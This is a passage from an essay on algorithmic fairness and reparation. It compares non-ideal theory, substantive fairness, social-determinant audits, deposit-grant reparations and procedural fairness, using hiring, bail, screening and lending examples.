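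Acting on the gap without understanding it can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment on graduate admissions in computer science, in which an algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their sex. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantaged women who applied to work on machine learning, which had fewer female applicants.

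They recommend non-ideal theory instead, which starts from a particular complaint. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they would find out what causes the problem, who can change it, and what each proposed remedy would do. In the lorry example, this means looking into the driving schools before adjusting the firm's hiring model. Non-ideal theory also allows for people who neglect their duties. Ideal theories often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so they give little guidance to a firm whose government has ignored the driving schools for years.

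Fazelpour and Lipton explain why a gap alone does not establish who has a duty to act, but they do not say who does. They acknowledge that a framework is still needed for judging when a decision-maker should or may intervene. Supporters of all four views could accept their method and still disagree about what to do with the results.

### Looking beyond the decision

Green proposes a three-step procedure for reformers, called substantive algorithmic fairness. Reformers first find out whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. They then choose reforms that address those problems, and only after that do they ask whether an algorithm could help.

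The reforms are either relational responses, which reduce the inequality that exists before a decision, or structural responses, which reduce the harm that follows from the decision. For bail, a relational response might be to improve access to education and housing, which lowers crime in poor neighbourhoods. A structural response would be to detain fewer people, or to support defendants whom a program rates as risky. Green reports that several places have stopped detaining people before trial when they are arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending.

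Green's main argument is that even a perfectly accurate risk score would perpetuate racial inequality. If discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that lead to more crime, an accurate program will recommend detaining more of them, and so penalise them again for the earlier injustice. Reforms outside the decision avoid the choice between calibration and equal error rates. The two still conflict mathematically while base rates differ, but the conflict matters less if a high score leads to help instead of jail.

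But a judge cannot build houses, and the lorry firm cannot reform every driving school. Green's procedure is clearer about what should change than about who should pay for it. The firm could still make a structural change itself by opening a well-paid career to people without licences, so that less depended on having one.

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine social determinants as well as race and sex. A social determinant is a condition that everyone in a place or institution shares and that is shaped largely by social forces such as public investment. School funding per pupil is one example, and a government can improve it. A postcode does not count because it is only a label for an area.

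Tang and colleagues examined first breast cancer screenings at an American hospital network that uses the same guideline everywhere. On average, white women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later than white women in the least deprived areas. An audit by race and sex would have missed this. In a simulation, giving women in deprived areas the screening ages of those in richer areas raised the number of cancers caught early from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 women screened. The researchers do not claim to have shown that local barriers caused the delay.

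Measures like these make it easier to assign a duty, because a particular body usually controls a school's funding or a clinic's opening hours. But they can miss discrimination within a place. If a driving school taught people from group A and turned away their neighbours from group B, both groups would live equally far from the nearest school, and only a comparison by group would reveal the problem.

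### Algorithmic reparation

*Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) argues that algorithms should help to redress past injustice, and that technical fairness methods always fall short because they rest on "algorithmic idealism". *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) proposes replacing fairness with repair and redress as the basis of algorithmic ethics.

So and colleagues examined what this could mean for home loans. In the 1930s, a federal agency graded American neighbourhoods from A (best) to D ("hazardous"), and gave a D to areas where ethnic minorities lived. The Federal Housing Administration then refused to insure mortgages there. Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, but lenders went on offering Black buyers worse terms. By 2019, the median white household had $184,000 in wealth and the median Black household $23,000. Black applicants therefore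 tend to have smaller deposits and more debt, and a lending program that assesses deposits and debt accurately will reject them more often.

The study estimates how the refusal to insure mortgages affected the wealth families built through their homes. It also uses a model of current lending decisions to calculate how much more money rejected Black applicants would need to qualify for a standard loan. If a lender requires a 20% deposit on a $250,000 house and an applicant has $20,000, the applicant needs another $30,000. Adding up these shortfalls gives the cost of a reparations programme.

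A deposit grant differs from lowering the lending standard for Black applicants. If the lender accepted the smaller deposit, the applicant would owe $230,000 and both sides would run a greater risk. With a grant, the applicant owes $200,000 and is as safe a borrower as anyone else with a 20% deposit. Whoever funds the grant bears the cost. The history suggests that the federal government is responsible, so even the narrowest view of repair could support a federally funded grant, though on that view a bank founded ten years ago would owe nothing.

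The calculation is less suitable as a measure of the debt. A family that lost a great deal but never applied for a mortgage would receive nothing, while a recent immigrant who was $30,000 short might receive the full amount. Whether this matters depends on what reparations are for, which philosophers dispute (Zhang 2023, *Redress and worldmaking*). The price of a deposit is the wrong figure if the aim is to compensate people for what they lost, but it is closer to the right one if the aim is a society in which Black families can buy homes as easily as white families. Even then, one payment may not be enough. Research cited by So and colleagues suggests that the wealth gap could persist after a lump sum because white families accumulate wealth faster.

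### Separating fair procedures from just outcomes

Hinsch disputes the idea that an unjust result makes a scoring procedure unfair. In Hinsch's view, a procedure with a legitimate purpose and reasonable accuracy treats people equally if its predictions are equally reliable for every group.

Hinsch rejects equal false positive rates as a separate requirement, because these rates describe people whose outcome is already known, and a bank doesn't know who will repay. One might object that the applicant does know. Similarly, an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb can use the false positive rate to estimate his risk of being wrongly stopped by security staff. Hinsch replies that the staff don't know what is in his bag until they search it, and that nobody has a general duty to act on what other people know about themselves.

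Hinsch also rejects the idea that a procedure can be unfair to a group. If the lorry firm has treated every applicant fairly, it would be puzzling to say that it had treated B unfairly. But Hinsch also requires, as a matter of distributive justice, that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and fit a just distribution across society. A low credit score caused by frequent moves, for example, does far more damage to a poor person than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch also thinks that the make-up of some groups, such as senior managers and political leaders, matters even if selection is fair, because their decisions shape other people's lives.

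But equal reliability is weak evidence that a procedure is fair. The bank that lends by postcode to avoid Black borrowers passes this test. Hinsch can condemn that bank for its purpose, but an auditor would not detect that purpose from the predictive values.

Hinsch and Green agree that accurate scores can make an unjust society worse. Green concludes that developers should consider those effects before calling an algorithm fair. Hinsch would let them call it procedurally fair and treat whether its burdens are just as a separate question, which a fair political process should ultimately decide. Hinsch's approach gives developers a clearer task, but there is a risk that nobody will address the question of burdens.

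### Costs to people who did no wrong

A common objection to programmes is that they burden innocent people. If the firm prefers applicants from B, some licence holders in A will miss out on jobs because of what driving schools did.

One reply is that these people lose only an advantage they should never have had. They now have a 50% chance of a job and would have had a 37.5% chance if B had held as many licences. A preference that lowered their chance to 37.5% would leave them, on average, where they would have been without the injustice. But the loss would fall entirely on the seven or eight people who missed out on a job because of the preference.

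A better reply is to choose a programme that spreads the cost. If lessons cost £3,000 per person, teaching 30 people in B would cost £90,000, or £1 each for 90,000 taxpayers. The taxpayers did no wrong either, but a small tax is easier to justify than the loss of a job, and people already pay taxes for many problems they did not cause.

Gains from better technology may also cover some of the cost. *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (2022) uses American credit records to examine a policy of setting separate lending cut-offs for poorer and richer neighbourhoods, so that equally creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan. The policy costs lenders less than they gain by switching to machine learning. They would still earn more by adopting the technology without the separate cut-offs, so the finding shows that they can afford the policy, but not that they have a duty to adopt it.

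### Benefits for the better-off

Critics also say that programmes for a group help the members who need it least. A hiring preference in Case 1 would do this. If the firm split its 45 jobs about equally between the groups, the people whom the driving schools turned away would get nothing, while B's 30 licence holders would have a 75% chance of a job, twice what they would have had without the injustice.

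Differences within a group can be large. Tang and colleagues found that the median income of African American women in California was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. They also analysed a model of college admissions with a rich and a poor region, in which a quota for minority applicants can make entry harder for majority applicants from the poor region than for minority applicants from the rich region.

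Suppose, for example, that a college takes the top 30% of minority applicants and the top 20% of others from each region. Scores in the rich region are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a minority applicant there needs 70. If scores in the poor region are spread evenly from 0 to 80, a majority applicant there needs only 64. If the poor region's schools improve and scores run from 0 to 95, that applicant needs 76, more than the minority applicant in the rich region. The quota therefore becomes harder to defend as the regions become more equal. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, but it is less surprising given that an applicant from the improved region also has less disadvantage to overcome. The model also leaves out discrimination against minority pupils within their own region, which would be a reason to help those in the rich one.

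A programme that targets the areas the government once marked as hazardous, instead of targeting people, would miss most Black families. According to the Urban Institute's *How People-Based Special Purpose Credit Programs Can Reduce the Racial Homeownership Gap*, only 8% of Black Americans live in those areas, and they are the third-largest group there.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the programme is meant to compensate victims or help people in need. A victim's claim to compensation doesn't depend on being poor, so a wealthy Black family that lost a house through government discrimination could still claim it. If the aim is to help people in need, that family's wealth should count against it, and a poor white family in the same street should qualify.

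### Using groups to end group inequality

A programme that classifies people by race may strengthen the habit of seeing them that way. The legal scholar Martha Minow, whose work Green draws on, calls this the dilemma of difference. Treating everyone alike can preserve the effects of past discrimination, while treating some people specially can stigmatise them as needing help.

Some critics argue that because a just society would ignore race, policy should ignore it now. Fazelpour and Lipton, following Anderson, cite this as a typical mistake of ideal theory. Even if the critics are right about a just society, ignoring race now would not necessarily bring one about. Driving schools, for example, could go on turning people away because of their race, and nobody would have the figures to prove it.

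Ignoring race can also make a programme less effective. So and D'Ignazio, in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, modelled several American housing programmes and estimated that race-conscious lending would be two to three times as effective at closing the housing wealth gap as other existing programmes. Their model measures wealth and not stigma, so the estimate doesn't fully answer Minow's worry. Green proposes reducing the need for special treatment by changing what comes before and after the decision, for instance by offering driving lessons to everyone in the lorry example.

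### Two ways of confusing the uses

Someone who calls every gap discrimination uses a reparative measure to accuse people of wrongdoing. If a regulator fined the lorry firm because its selection-rate ratio was 0.5, the fine would punish it even though it had treated licence holders alike, and the driving schools would carry on as before. The firm could avoid another fine by manipulating the ratio without helping anyone in B.

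The opposite error is to treat a clean audit as proof that nothing is owed. Fazelpour and Lipton warn that companies can use a parity statistic as a "certificate of fairness". They cite Pymetrics, a hiring platform that called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone. Comparisons between groups can also miss wrongs that everyone suffers. A judge who refused parole to every prisoner without reading the files would give each of them a grievance but still pass any test of equal treatment.

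These errors often come from the same belief, that an inequality needs a remedy only if the audited body has discriminated. A campaigner who holds this belief and wants the licence gap closed has to accuse the firm. A manager who holds it and can refute the accusation will think the gap needs no remedy. If both gave up the belief, the firm could publish its figures without admitting guilt, and the campaigner could use them to press the driving schools and the state.
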